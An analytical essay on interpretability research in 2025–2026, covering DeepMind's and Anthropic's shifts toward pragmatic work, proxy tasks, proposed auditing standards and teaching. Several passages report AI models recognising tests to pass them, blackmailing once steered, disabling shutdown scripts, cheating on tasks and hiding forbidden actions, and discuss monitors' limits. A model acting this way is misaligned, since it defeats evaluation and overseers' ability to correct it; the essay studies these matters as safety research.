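Some researchers would judge interpretability by what its findings let people do, rather than wait for better concepts. They would happily use a method that nobody fully understands if it solved an important problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites work in explainable AI from 2017 that already judged explanations by their use.

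Interpretability has produced some useful results, and *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) gives several examples. In 2013 two researchers used a new way of explaining an image model's outputs to find a better classifier, and the discovery of induction heads later led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Potts thinks the list could be very long. But these examples only partly answer the sceptics' complaint that interpretability is hard to find among the major advances in AI.

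### DeepMind gives up on complete reverse engineering

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. The team now works on whatever it thinks will most help artificial general intelligence (AGI) turn out well, AGI being AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Neel Nanda is one of the field's founding figures and wrote the popular guide to it. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, the most ambitious version of the field that Nanda once dreamed of is "probably dead".

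The team was disappointed with the results of the ambitious work, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still reconstructed activations with a large error. Networks compensated for missing parts, which made the results of ablations harder to interpret. Networks built to be readable showed no sign of becoming efficient enough for leading models. Nanda and colleagues suspect that a network has some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect its performance. They think the field's successes came from the legible structure, and that researchers have made little progress on the heuristics.

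Models had also become more interesting to study, because some now recognised tests, cheated on tasks or pretended to share their developers' aims, which earlier models hardly ever did. Researchers had learned to train hidden goals into models, so they could check an investigator's answer against the known goal. The team thought AGI might arrive within two to five years, so it particularly valued work that would produce useful results by then.

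### The test that Claude recognised

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave the model chances to misbehave, and it misbehaved 0% of the time. This result was misleading, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

Lindsey's team dealt with this by steering. They took the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and treated the difference as a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk the day after the announcement, Nanda called the technique "incredibly stupid" and the work really impactful. Researchers had spent years on sparse autoencoders, partly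 in the hope of finding cleaner directions, but these did no better. Nanda concludes that people can do important work with a very incomplete understanding of a model.

The 8% is hard to interpret because the direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case steering would have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility but don't think it happened. Ruling it out requires finding out what the direction represents, which is an ordinary interpretability question. The result also depends on which direction is chosen. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't make it more willing to blackmail people. A team that tried only one of those might have concluded that the model was safe.

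The project also began as idle curiosity, when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They noticed that it blackmailed people more. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. The pragmatists' favourite example therefore supports their standard of success more than their advice about how to work.

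### Proxy tasks

That advice is to give each project a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is a real step towards AGI going well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so researchers also pick a proxy task they can attempt now, such as suppressing the same behaviour in Sonnet 4.5. A proxy is good if succeeding at it would make the researchers believe they had moved closer to the North Star.

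The team adopted this approach after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had spent months reducing their reconstruction error without knowing how much this mattered. It learned more by trying to use them. They were good for discovering the unexpected, but simpler tools usually worked better when the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

Proxies can mislead as well. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie. They recommend that researchers keep looking for ways a method could do well on the proxy without achieving the real goal, and replace the proxy when that happens.

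They also tell researchers to try the simplest method first. In one DeepMind experiment, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and warned it that it would shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The team read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they clarified that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network. However, another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every model's behaviour.

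A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In one study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who didn't know what it was, to discover it. The test was good but imperfect, because the investigators had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever search. Even predicting how a particular edit will change a model's behaviour can count as a proxy task.

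Olah and colleagues asked for falsifiable predictions of this kind in 2020, so the proposal is less radical than it sounds. It mainly adds that researchers shouldn't state the prediction purely in the field's own terms. "This latent represents evaluation awareness" is weak evidence, while "steering with this vector makes the model blackmail people more often" is better. The rule seems sensible because researchers still dispute what terms like "feature" mean, but they can agree on whether a model blackmailed someone.

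### Actionable interpretability

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, apply a similar standard to the whole field. They call research actionable if it produces insights about a model that lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of some goal outside interpretability. DeepMind's team cares mainly about the risks from AGI, but Orgad and colleagues also include goals such as improving performance, helping doctors decide when to trust a model, and teaching people new ideas. In one of their examples, researchers extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

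They grade research on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action, from a vague remark that the work "could inform safety research" to full instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. A proposal for changing how developers train models could be very concrete but have no validation if nobody has tried it. Methods that edit a fact stored in a model's weights score highly on both, because researchers have specified the edit and tested the result.

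Those editing methods also show why papers should be graded carefully. They drew on a 2021 paper that described a transformer's neuron blocks as a kind of memory. Orgad and colleagues rate that paper low on both dimensions. A reviewer who judged it only by its immediate use would have marked it down, and a strict funder might have rejected it. Orgad and colleagues say such exploratory work is essential and that they don't want every paper to be immediately actionable.

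As evidence of a problem, they cite a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a major machine learning conference. For 21.8% of the submitted papers, at least one reviewer flagged the work as insufficiently actionable. This figure is hard to interpret. People who submit to a workshop with that name have presumably tried to be actionable, so the share in the field as a whole could be much higher. But the figure may also overstate the problem, since one reviewer's objection was enough for a paper to count. An earlier study of citations may be more informative. It found that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas, and seldom credit the papers with changing how they train, design or evaluate models.

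Orgad and colleagues blame incentives more than a lack of methods. Journals and conferences accept a new method without an application, while reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Researchers also tend to compare interpretability methods only with one another, which Orgad and colleagues call grading on a curve. Their checklist asks researchers to:

1. identify a problem that the work should eventually help to solve;
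2. decide who would act on the findings, such as developers, doctors or regulators;
3. propose what those people could do;
4. try it, where possible, and measure the effects;
5. use large models and realistic data;
6. check that the result beats standard methods such as prompting, holds up in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact and is useful to its audience.

The fifth item is difficult for researchers outside the leading companies. Most interpretability methods need access to a model's weights and activations, and the companies keep those of their strongest models private. A strict test of usefulness would therefore favour researchers at a few firms. Nanda and colleagues reply that simple methods help outsiders because they need less computing power, but outsiders would still lack access to the models.

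### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to explain networks fully in terms of their components. Lindsey reports that the team now looks for misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words, traces the causes of unwanted behaviour, and tries to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. The team still does some basic science, including research on how models think and generalise, but it now studies models at several levels of abstraction instead of mainly looking for their smallest parts.

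The reasons are mostly practical. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so Anthropic needs to find out why and explain it publicly. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepMind's researchers solved the shutdown puzzle by reading what Gemini wrote, but that might not work with a model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

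The best argument for using interpretability now is that a monitor can be useful if it catches some problems that other methods miss. Anthropic doesn't yet trust its activation-to-text monitors as its main defence, and it would be dangerous to treat a monitor finding no problems as evidence that a model is safe.

### The defence of ambition

Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse networks at OpenAI, replied to DeepMind within days. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao argues that researchers should keep trying to understand networks fully. Gao was speaking personally, not for OpenAI's interpretability team.

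Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, which can be misleading. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing, and often reveals that the programmer had unknowingly made several false assumptions. Gao thinks researchers will need something like a debugger to distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming and waiting for an opportunity.

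Gao also worries about what will happen when models change. Someone who fixes software by toggling settings until it works can't predict when it will break again, and Gao thinks many pragmatic safety methods could fail just as unpredictably. Researchers who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it no longer works on a new model.

Nanda and colleagues think that researchers doing long-term work without clear feedback can't tell whether they are making progress. Gao answers that ambitious work has good feedback. Researchers can replace a model's real activations with ones predicted from an explanation and see how much worse the model performs. Tigges and colleagues later ran a test of this kind on neurons. Researchers can also disrupt everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour persists. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of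 these tests. Gao considers this good news because there is so much room to improve, but it also means that those tests can't yet show which method is better, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now.

Gao's best evidence is that circuits have become simpler. A well-known circuit from 2022 used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, for one simple behaviour. The weight-sparse networks handle behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the new circuits come from networks that researchers trained to be simple. Gao hopes to produce a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and to learn from it how to make a readable GPT-2. In late 2026, that goal still looks far from the models people worry about.

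One commenter objected that "full understanding" is impossible, since a capable model contains far more detail than a person could hold in mind. Defining it as the ability to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time, doesn't avoid the problem, because a reliable answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network would overturn it. And if the aim is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, the commenter couldn't see what makes it ambitious rather than pragmatic. This is a good objection to calling the goal "full understanding", but a weaker objection to the research. The commenter likes most of the ambitious projects and wants them to continue.

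Newer work has reopened the question of whether the ambitious goal is feasible. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are already readable, one of the main obstacles that discouraged DeepMind is smaller than it seemed. But according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Potts thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. It isn't clear what that is a percentage of, but no one in this debate thinks the figure is high.

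### When the numbers go up

A different worry is that judging work by its usefulness will discourage research aimed at understanding. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh imagines two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for how much they improve some chosen result. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of time and resources, yet pragmatists compare it with methods that ignore the internals and need little of either. The projects that survive will be those that beat these methods, whether or not they teach researchers anything. yogesh thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the chosen result.

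Tools that translate activations into text are yogesh's main example, since they may describe thoughts the model never had, and researchers can't trace which part of the activations produced a description. This weakness matters as much for catching a misbehaving model as for understanding one, because a monitor that reports nonexistent thoughts will raise false alarms. Usefulness and understanding are therefore more closely connected than yogesh allows, at least when the practical test is hard.

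Joshi and colleagues raise a stronger objection. They accept that proxy tasks can be useful, but argue that success on one doesn't by itself show when the method will work elsewhere. For example, ablating a circuit can remove a behaviour on the test prompts but fail on new ones. Similarly, an intervention that makes a model refuse harmful requests in an experiment may still fail against a new trick for getting round the model's safeguards.

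This matters a great deal for the Sonnet 4.5 case, because proxy tasks are meant to help researchers learn about models that don't exist yet. Nanda and colleagues do tell researchers to test under varied conditions, but they still need some reason to think that the next model resembles this one in the relevant respects, and a higher score doesn't provide one. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify which causal question they have answered and which other explanations still fit the evidence. They present this as a complement to pragmatic work, which seems right.

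Others defend research driven by curiosity. A commenter on the DeepMind announcement pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted in advance how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Nanda and colleagues mostly concede the point. They disagree among themselves about how much undirected research the field needs, and claim only that one more researcher would currently do more good on pragmatic work. Estimates from 2025 give that claim some support. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* put 100 to 200 full-time researchers on that approach, while its *Other interpretability* put 30 to 60 on a mixed group that includes pragmatic work. The categories are rough, since Sharkey is on both lists, and the balance has probably shifted since Anthropic changed its priorities.

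### A paradigm or a funding rule

Another commenter on the announcement thought that a field proves it has become paradigmatic by solving practical problems, and quoted Kuhn in support. Kuhn did write that paradigms gain their status by solving a few problems that practitioners consider acute. Franklin's theory of electricity, for example, gained support by explaining the Leyden jar. Masterman thought that normal science typically starts with a trick that works before anyone has a theory of it. Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's is a good candidate for such a trick.

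Machine learning is an encouraging precedent. Orgad and colleagues describe how it matured by requiring new methods to do better on shared benchmarks, which moved from toy problems to realistic ones. It did so without an agreed theory of why networks work. But researchers also shared network designs and training methods that others could copy and extend. A benchmark can show that someone has solved a problem, but unlike Kuhn's exemplars, it doesn't help the next researcher see how a new problem is like the old one.

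Usefulness also means different things to different people. A radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on medically relevant features, while a developer wants to know what to fix, and the same explanation could satisfy one and be useless to the other. The pragmatists also don't mind whether the best method comes from interpretability. In the shutdown case, the best method was reading and rewriting text. Judging by usefulness can help a funder compare very different projects, but it can't unify a field, because it doesn't specify what the field's members have in common.

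Judging interpretability by its usefulness works best where people can check the results independently. The Wassermann test for syphilis became useful even though its inventors started from false assumptions, because doctors could check its results against patients who clearly had the disease. Researchers seldom have AI models they know to be deceptive, except those in which someone has planted the deception. Without such models, they need some understanding of why a method works before they can tell whether it is useful.

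### Why two laboratories changed course

In a Kuhnian crisis, researchers lose confidence in a programme because they have failed to solve its problems. DeepMind's decision fits this description fairly well. One long-standing sceptic called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and said the community had followed its leading figures too readily. But the team also had new problems it wanted to study and thought time might be short, so disappointment only partly explains the decision.

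Anthropic's decision looks more like a response to urgency. A team that has to investigate real attacks by its company's models would probably change its priorities even if its old programme were going well, so the decision is weak evidence about whether full understanding is possible. If researchers without such pressures gave up too, that would be more worrying for the ambitious programme, but several of them, including those at Goodfire, have become more optimistic.

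The case that interpretability is a mature field is weaker. Anthropic now uses it in safety audits and live monitoring, so it is not purely speculative. But engineers in a mature field usually know how often their instruments fail, and can rely on them without asking the inventors what a reading means.

The two decisions are also not independent judgments. DeepMind's main example was the work of Lindsey's team at Anthropic, and Lindsey commented on a draft of the DeepMind announcement a year before describing Anthropic's change of direction. Lindsey also commented on a draft of Gao's reply.

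## The case for writing shared standards and textbooks now

Engineers who rely on an interpretability tool need written guidance on how to use it and how to tell when it has failed. In June 2026 Michael Lan and colleagues, most of them at the company Martian, argued in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that researchers know enough to start writing that guidance. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour, and ask how anyone considering AI for medical diagnosis could know which study to trust.

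### Reviewing that continues after publication

Lan and colleagues think that much of what researchers know about published papers is never published itself. Failed replications, small corrections and abandoned follow-ups end up in forum comments, Discord servers and threads on X, where newcomers rarely find them. In one forum comment, a researcher reported retesting a famous circuit in GPT-2 with a different method and recovering only a fraction of the original effect. When a paper about autoencoders on random networks started an argument in 2025, Samuel Marks replied that people had already done the experiment at least three times.

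The proposal has three parts:

1. A public platform would collect results that are too small or too negative for a paper. Anyone could question a single plot at any time, and researchers would get credit on their profiles for replications and reviews. This would supplement peer review.
2. Users would propose guidelines, such as "run this test on every circuit", and argue about them with evidence. Professional auditors could draw on these arguments when they write official rules. Over time, the guidelines might turn into textbooks or reference manuals.
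3. Software would record which assumptions, experiments and other claims each claim depends on. If one of them turned out to be false, everyone following the claim would get a warning.

The third part is the most original. Many papers, for example, assume superposition, which Cammarata now disputes. A good record of dependencies would show which papers need rechecking. But people would still have to decide whether Cammarata is right, because the software can't. Lan and colleagues would let the software suggest a score for each claim, and people could ignore that score.

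The platform also has no users yet, as they admit. They point to lively discussions on the forum LessWrong as evidence that people would take part. But those discussions already happen without the platform, so they don't show that researchers would do the duller work of replicating and filing results.

The paper's appendix illustrates this with an imaginary audit. A model reads short descriptions of patients and labels possible heart attacks "urgent". Researchers claim to have found the components responsible by patching. The auditors obtain the exact model, prompts and random seeds, check that the altered prompts still read naturally, and repeat some of the experiments on new cases. All of this goes well, but the auditors then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of "urgent", which can rise for the wrong reason.

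A model gives every possible output a raw score z, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(urgent) = e^z(urgent) / (the sum of e^z over all outputs)

Suppose "urgent" and "non-urgent" both have a logit of 2, and the only other output has a logit of 3. The probability of "urgent" is then 7.4 / (7.4 + 7.4 + 20.1), or 21%. If patching a component lowers the third logit to 0, the probability rises to 7.4 / (7.4 + 7.4 + 1), or 47%, but "urgent" and "non-urgent" are still equally likely. The auditors therefore use the difference z(urgent) − z(non-urgent), which in this example is zero before and after patching. Some of the components that had looked important have almost no effect on this difference, and the auditors reject the study's main claim.

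Logit differences are the right measure in this case. But if the question were whether the model gives a usable label at all, the probability of a label would be the better measure, and an auditor whose checklist only said "use logit differences" would get that case wrong.

### What a standard could fix

People who argue for or against standards often have different things in mind. A standard could fix:

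- reporting, meaning what researchers have to disclose, such as the model version, prompts, random seeds and thresholds;
- tests of evidence, meaning the checks a claim should pass before others rely on it, such as trying the method on an untrained network;
- methods and theory, meaning which techniques researchers should use and what the basic terms mean.

The platform wouldn't fix any of these by itself, but the sample guidelines from Lan and colleagues cover all three. These rules, which seem hard to object to, would have researchers report every detail of an intervention, run null controls, and check that an autoencoder finds the same features when retrained from a different random start.

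The sample definitions are more contentious. They come from causal abstraction, so a "feature" is a part of the proposed algorithm with a specific causal role. Researchers who train autoencoders use the word for something they find in the activations, often before anyone has proposed an algorithm. Lan and colleagues also cite theoretical work suggesting that causal abstraction can become too permissive to be informative, which makes it an odd foundation for a shared vocabulary. They say they aren't trying to settle specific guidelines yet and offer these definitions only as examples. Still, the examples show how easily a modest proposal about good practice can end up favouring one research programme over another.

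Some of the rules also conflict. Researchers are supposed to remove any component that a circuit doesn't need, but also to watch for the hydra effect, in which a backup component takes over when the main one fails. The backup looks unnecessary until then, so a researcher who followed the first rule might delete a component that the second is meant to protect.

### What happened with microarrays

Lan and colleagues are confident in guidelines partly because of precedents from other fields, such as MIAME, the "minimum information about a microarray experiment". A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once by detecting how strongly material from a sample sticks to spots of known DNA.

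Brazma, Hingamp and colleagues (2001), in *Minimum information about a microarray experiment (MIAME)*, proposed the standard because researchers could hardly use one another's data. Most measurements were relative to a reference sample, and laboratories rarely used the same reference. Published results often left out any evidence of how reliable each measurement was. Under MIAME, researchers would describe:

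1. the design of the experiment;
2. the array and every spot on it;
3. the samples and how they prepared them;
4. the conditions under which the samples met the array;
5. the measurements, from the original images to the final table;
6. the adjustments that made different arrays comparable.

Brazma and colleagues deliberately didn't prescribe any equipment, software or method of analysis, because the technology was changing too quickly. They didn't even know whether natural units for gene activity existed. They also disagreed about the standard, with a considerable minority thinking researchers shouldn't have to provide the original images.

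MIAME, the reporting standard for microarray experiments, is good evidence that a field can standardise its reporting before it settles its foundations. Interpretability researchers who disagree about what a circuit is can still report what value they put in place of an ablated activation. MIAME also let manufacturers keep the DNA sequence on a spot secret if they disclosed the longer reference sequence it came from. A similar compromise is harder to think of for an AI company that won't release a model's weights.

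Journals took up MIAME quickly. *Nature*, *Cell* and *The Lancet* adopted it at the request of the society that developed it (Defrancesco, *Journal trio embraces MIAME*). In *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories* (2004), Ball, Brazma and colleagues asked journals to also require researchers to deposit their data publicly. By 2009 most scientific journals required papers to follow the guidelines, according to Brazma's *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* (2009).

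Researchers were slower to comply. Piwowar (2011), in *Who Shares?*, searched the two main public databases for data from 11,603 microarray papers. The share of papers with data in either database rose from under 5% in 2001 to between 30% and 35% in 2007–2009, or about 45% after allowing for datasets the search missed. So eight years after the standard appeared, more than half of recent papers had apparently not made their data public. The search also did not check whether the descriptions of the data were complete.

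In *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (2009), Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 papers published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006. The journal had also published the MIAME standard, and one of the standard's creators was on the team. They reproduced two results in principle and six partially or with discrepancies. They couldn't reproduce the other ten, mainly because the data weren't available.

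Nobody knows how much worse things would have been without MIAME. Piwowar found that authors were more likely to share data if their journal had a fairly strong policy, which suggests that enforcement helps, although such journals may also attract more careful authors. Enforcement is a particular problem for interpretability because much of the field's best-known work appeared in blog posts and on company research pages, where no journal can refuse it.

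MIAME outlasted the technology it was written for. When new sequencing machines offered another way to measure gene activity, its makers wrote a similar list, MINSEQE, for them. A major American repository builds its submission forms around both lists, according to NCBI's *MIAME and MINSEQE guidelines*. The society behind them, later renamed the FGED Society, has closed.

### What happened with clinical evidence

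GRADE, another of the precedents, is a system for rating how much confidence a body of medical evidence deserves. *Rapid reviews methods series* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2024) describes how reviewers grade the evidence for one outcome at a time, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies usually at low. Reviewers can lower the grade for flawed studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates or signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it. For example, evidence from trials with serious flaws and imprecise estimates would typically fall two steps, from high to low.

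GRADE makes reviewers more consistent. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013), Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues had people rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among members of the group that develops GRADE. The experts agreed no better than the students when they relied on intuition. There were only 25 raters, but the improvement was large.

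Consistent grades can still be uninformative. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2016), in *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades*, tested whether an American version of GRADE could predict which estimates would remain stable as new evidence came in. They gave reviewers 160 summaries of evidence of varying quality to grade, on questions that high-quality evidence had since answered, and checked whether each summary's estimate agreed with the later answer. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Estimates with high grades held up less often than people expected, and those with low grades more often.

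A good checklist would probably make auditors of interpretability research agree with one another, but their agreement wouldn't show that the claims they approve are true. Checking this is easier in interpretability than in medicine, because researchers can build networks whose mechanisms they already know. Lan and colleagues recommend a collection of 86 such networks for testing methods. They could also use these networks to test their own guidelines, by having auditors judge claims about them without being told the mechanisms.

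Uptake has also been patchy. Zhang, Wu and Liu (2022) report in *A methodologic survey on use of the GRADE approach in evidence syntheses* that more than 110 organisations in 19 countries have endorsed GRADE. But of the 445 reviews they examined from leading urology and nephrology journals, only 60 used it in its standard form, and 11 of those didn't rate the evidence outcome by outcome, which is a basic part of the system.

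### The objections to starting now

Lan and colleagues want to start discussing shared standards and textbooks now, before the literature becomes too large and varied to organise. The most obvious objection is that it is too early. They reply that they don't want to impose a finished framework, and that the discussion will reveal where people disagree. They also point out that regulators already demand explanations. For example, American lenders who refuse credit because of someone's spending must identify which behaviour was responsible.

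This reply works for the platform, because it isn't too early for a place to argue about guidelines, but it makes the proposal smaller. Someone eventually has to declare a guideline ready for auditors, and Lan and colleagues say only that nobody should trust the system until people have tested and refined it in practice. People had refined GRADE for years before Gartlehner's team found that a version of it predicted so little. The promise that everything will stay open to revision isn't very reassuring either, because the designers of the 1852 French chemistry syllabus also thought their compromise was temporary.

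Others worry that standards will be too restrictive. Proponents reply that guidelines should be minimal and that the community should remove any rule it can't justify. This principle is sensible, but the sample guidelines don't always follow it. One listed goal is for every confirmed claim to pass three separate tests on data unlike the researchers' original data. Few existing circuits would pass, and the requirement might prevent exploratory studies from starting.

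Rules made for one kind of research can also fit another badly. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Extent of the Use of GRADE in Campbell Systematic Reviews*, looked at 234 reviews of social policy, a field where GRADE is optional, and found that 46 had used it. They note that reviewers in this field have trouble with GRADE's rule about inconsistent results, because a social programme may well affect different groups differently. A standard designed around circuits could easily cause the same trouble for researchers who translate activations into text, since they don't propose circuits.

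The last objection is that the techniques change too fast. Lan and colleagues answer that patching, steering and circuit discovery will last, just as good programming habits have outlived many programming tools. They are probably right about patching, which researchers from rival programmes use to test their claims. The rest of their answer is weaker. A manual from 2024 would have given sparse autoencoders a central place, and several of the sample guidelines are about problems that only autoencoders have. MIAME suggests a better answer, which is that disclosure rules can survive a change of technique because they don't depend on the technique being right.

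Lan and colleagues argue that even pragmatists, who care only whether a method works, need guidelines, because someone has to define "works". A steering method may do well on a benchmark but fail on cases the benchmark left out. This is their most convincing reply to pragmatists, and Nanda's team would presumably accept it, since they made much the same point about lie detectors.

### What students already learn

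Universities are already teaching interpretability without a shared standard. Stanford's CS221M, first offered in spring 2026, received more than 200 applications (Stanford, 2026). That spring, Northeastern University (2026) ran Neural Mechanics, a course in which teams that included a specialist from another discipline tried to write publishable papers. A separate Northeastern seminar, *Actionable Interpretability* (2026), focused on how to make the methods useful in practice. There is also a self-published online book, *First Principles of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tsugrii, 2026), which covers the field in 15 short chapters.

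| Topic | Stanford | Neural Mechanics | Actionable Interpretability | Tsugrii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching or other causal tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No chapter |
| Steering | Yes | Yes | Yes | No chapter |
| Sparse autoencoders | In the course description | No session | Yes, with a critique | Yes |
| Circuits | No session by that name | The GPT-2 circuit for completing a sentence with the right name | Induction heads, and tests of circuits in general | Induction heads |
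| Theory of causal abstraction | Yes | No session | No session | No chapter |
| Effects on human users | No session | Part of one session | Several sessions | No chapter |

All three courses teach the basic techniques of probing a model, intervening on its activations and steering it. They overlap much less in which results they teach. The two Northeastern courses ran in the same term, but their main reading lists share only three papers. One of these is about locating and editing facts in a GPT model. Neural Mechanics uses it to teach where a model stores facts, while the other course uses it to teach how to change them and pairs it with a paper on whether people should.

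The syllabuses also reflect who teaches the courses. Stanford's has a session on the theory of causal abstraction, which one of its instructors, Atticus Geiger, helped develop. The laboratory that runs Neural Mechanics produced the paper on locating facts. None of the three schedules has a session on parameter decomposition. Kaiser found much the same with Feynman diagrams, which spread through people and changed from place to place. But the groups do mix. David Bau of Northeastern, Neel Nanda, Jack Lindsey and Naomi Saphra gave guest lectures at Stanford, so its students heard from people who disagree about what the field is for.

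Outside universities, many people learn from ARENA, a public training curriculum. Lan and colleagues credit it with making the field's experimental methods systematic, but say such resources don't cover how to audit someone else's study.

Explainable AI has had a standard book for longer. Christoph Molnar published the first edition of *Interpretable Machine Learning* in 2019. A 2022 forum post, *[Book] Interpretable Machine Learning*, recommended it to AI safety researchers as a guide to the rest of the field and said it "seems very canon". At that time the book covered simple models such as decision trees, along with LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, and it probably didn't explain patching. It overlaps little with the 2026 courses. Stanford and Neural Mechanics each spend a session or less on scoring inputs, and the other Northeastern course assigns a well-known paper on how saliency maps can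 mislead.

The evidence is mixed on the signs of a settled field that Kuhn and his critics describe. Students in different groups learn many of the same techniques, but they don't yet work through the same solved problems, and their books don't start from the same concepts. Students in a settled field would also doubt their own skill before the method, but *Actionable Interpretability* teaches the opposite habit. For many of the readings, one student has to point out the work's strengths and another has to attack it. The session on sparse autoencoders pairs a paper that extracts features from a large model with one that gets interpretable results from random networks.

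Grading is weaker evidence of whether the field has settled. All three courses rely heavily on research projects and none lists a final exam, but graduate seminars in established subjects often work this way too.

### What a textbook would fix

Writing a textbook, unlike writing a reporting standard, requires choosing a theory, or at least an order of topics that suits one. Tsugrii introduces features, superposition and the toy models, in that order, before circuits and the techniques for finding them. Even in the table of notation, Tsugrii writes that a model often has far more features than dimensions "due to superposition". In January 2026 this was a reasonable summary of what many researchers believed. By November, researchers who study single neurons had cast doubt on it.

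A book on a website is easy to correct, so little harm has been done. A printed textbook with the same structure, adopted by a few large courses, would be much harder to change. Its students would learn superposition as part of the field's basic vocabulary, just as Lavoisier's readers learned the mistaken idea that oxygen makes acids.

The case for acting now is strongest for reporting standards. Researchers could agree this year to publish their prompts, seeds, thresholds and failed attempts without anyone having to give up a theory. Tests of evidence are worth drafting if someone checks them against networks with known mechanisms before auditors rely on them. A methods textbook could already be useful if it taught students how to run a patching experiment and what can go wrong. For theory, a reading list that pairs each method with its strongest criticism is probably the best format for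 now.

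## Whether there are settled exemplars

Courses in 2026 share techniques more than results, but a few results appear almost wherever people teach mechanistic interpretability. The best known are induction heads, the way small networks do modular addition, and a circuit in GPT-2 that picks the right name to end a sentence. If these are exemplars in Kuhn's sense, they should have survived re-examination, and researchers should have solved new problems by copying them.

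### Adding on a clock

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the possible sums. The network quickly memorised those sums but learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

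Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to turn numbers into angles. On a 12-hour dial, the method works like this:

1. Record each number's position as two coordinates, how far up and how far right it is from the centre. These are the cosine and sine of its angle from 12. Nine is at 270°, or (0, −1), and five is at 150°, or (−0.87, 0.5).
2. Combine the coordinates using two identities from school trigonometry:

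   cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

   sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, the position of 2. Every possible answer is then scored by the cosine of its angle from that point. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

A score of 0.87 is so close to 1 that a little noise could produce the wrong answer. The network avoids this by using several dials with the numbers in different orders. On a dial where each step is 150° instead of 30°, the correct answer, 2, still scores 1, but 1 and 3 now score −0.87. Adding the two dials' scores gives 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. The 113-hour network used five dials, which the researchers call key frequencies.

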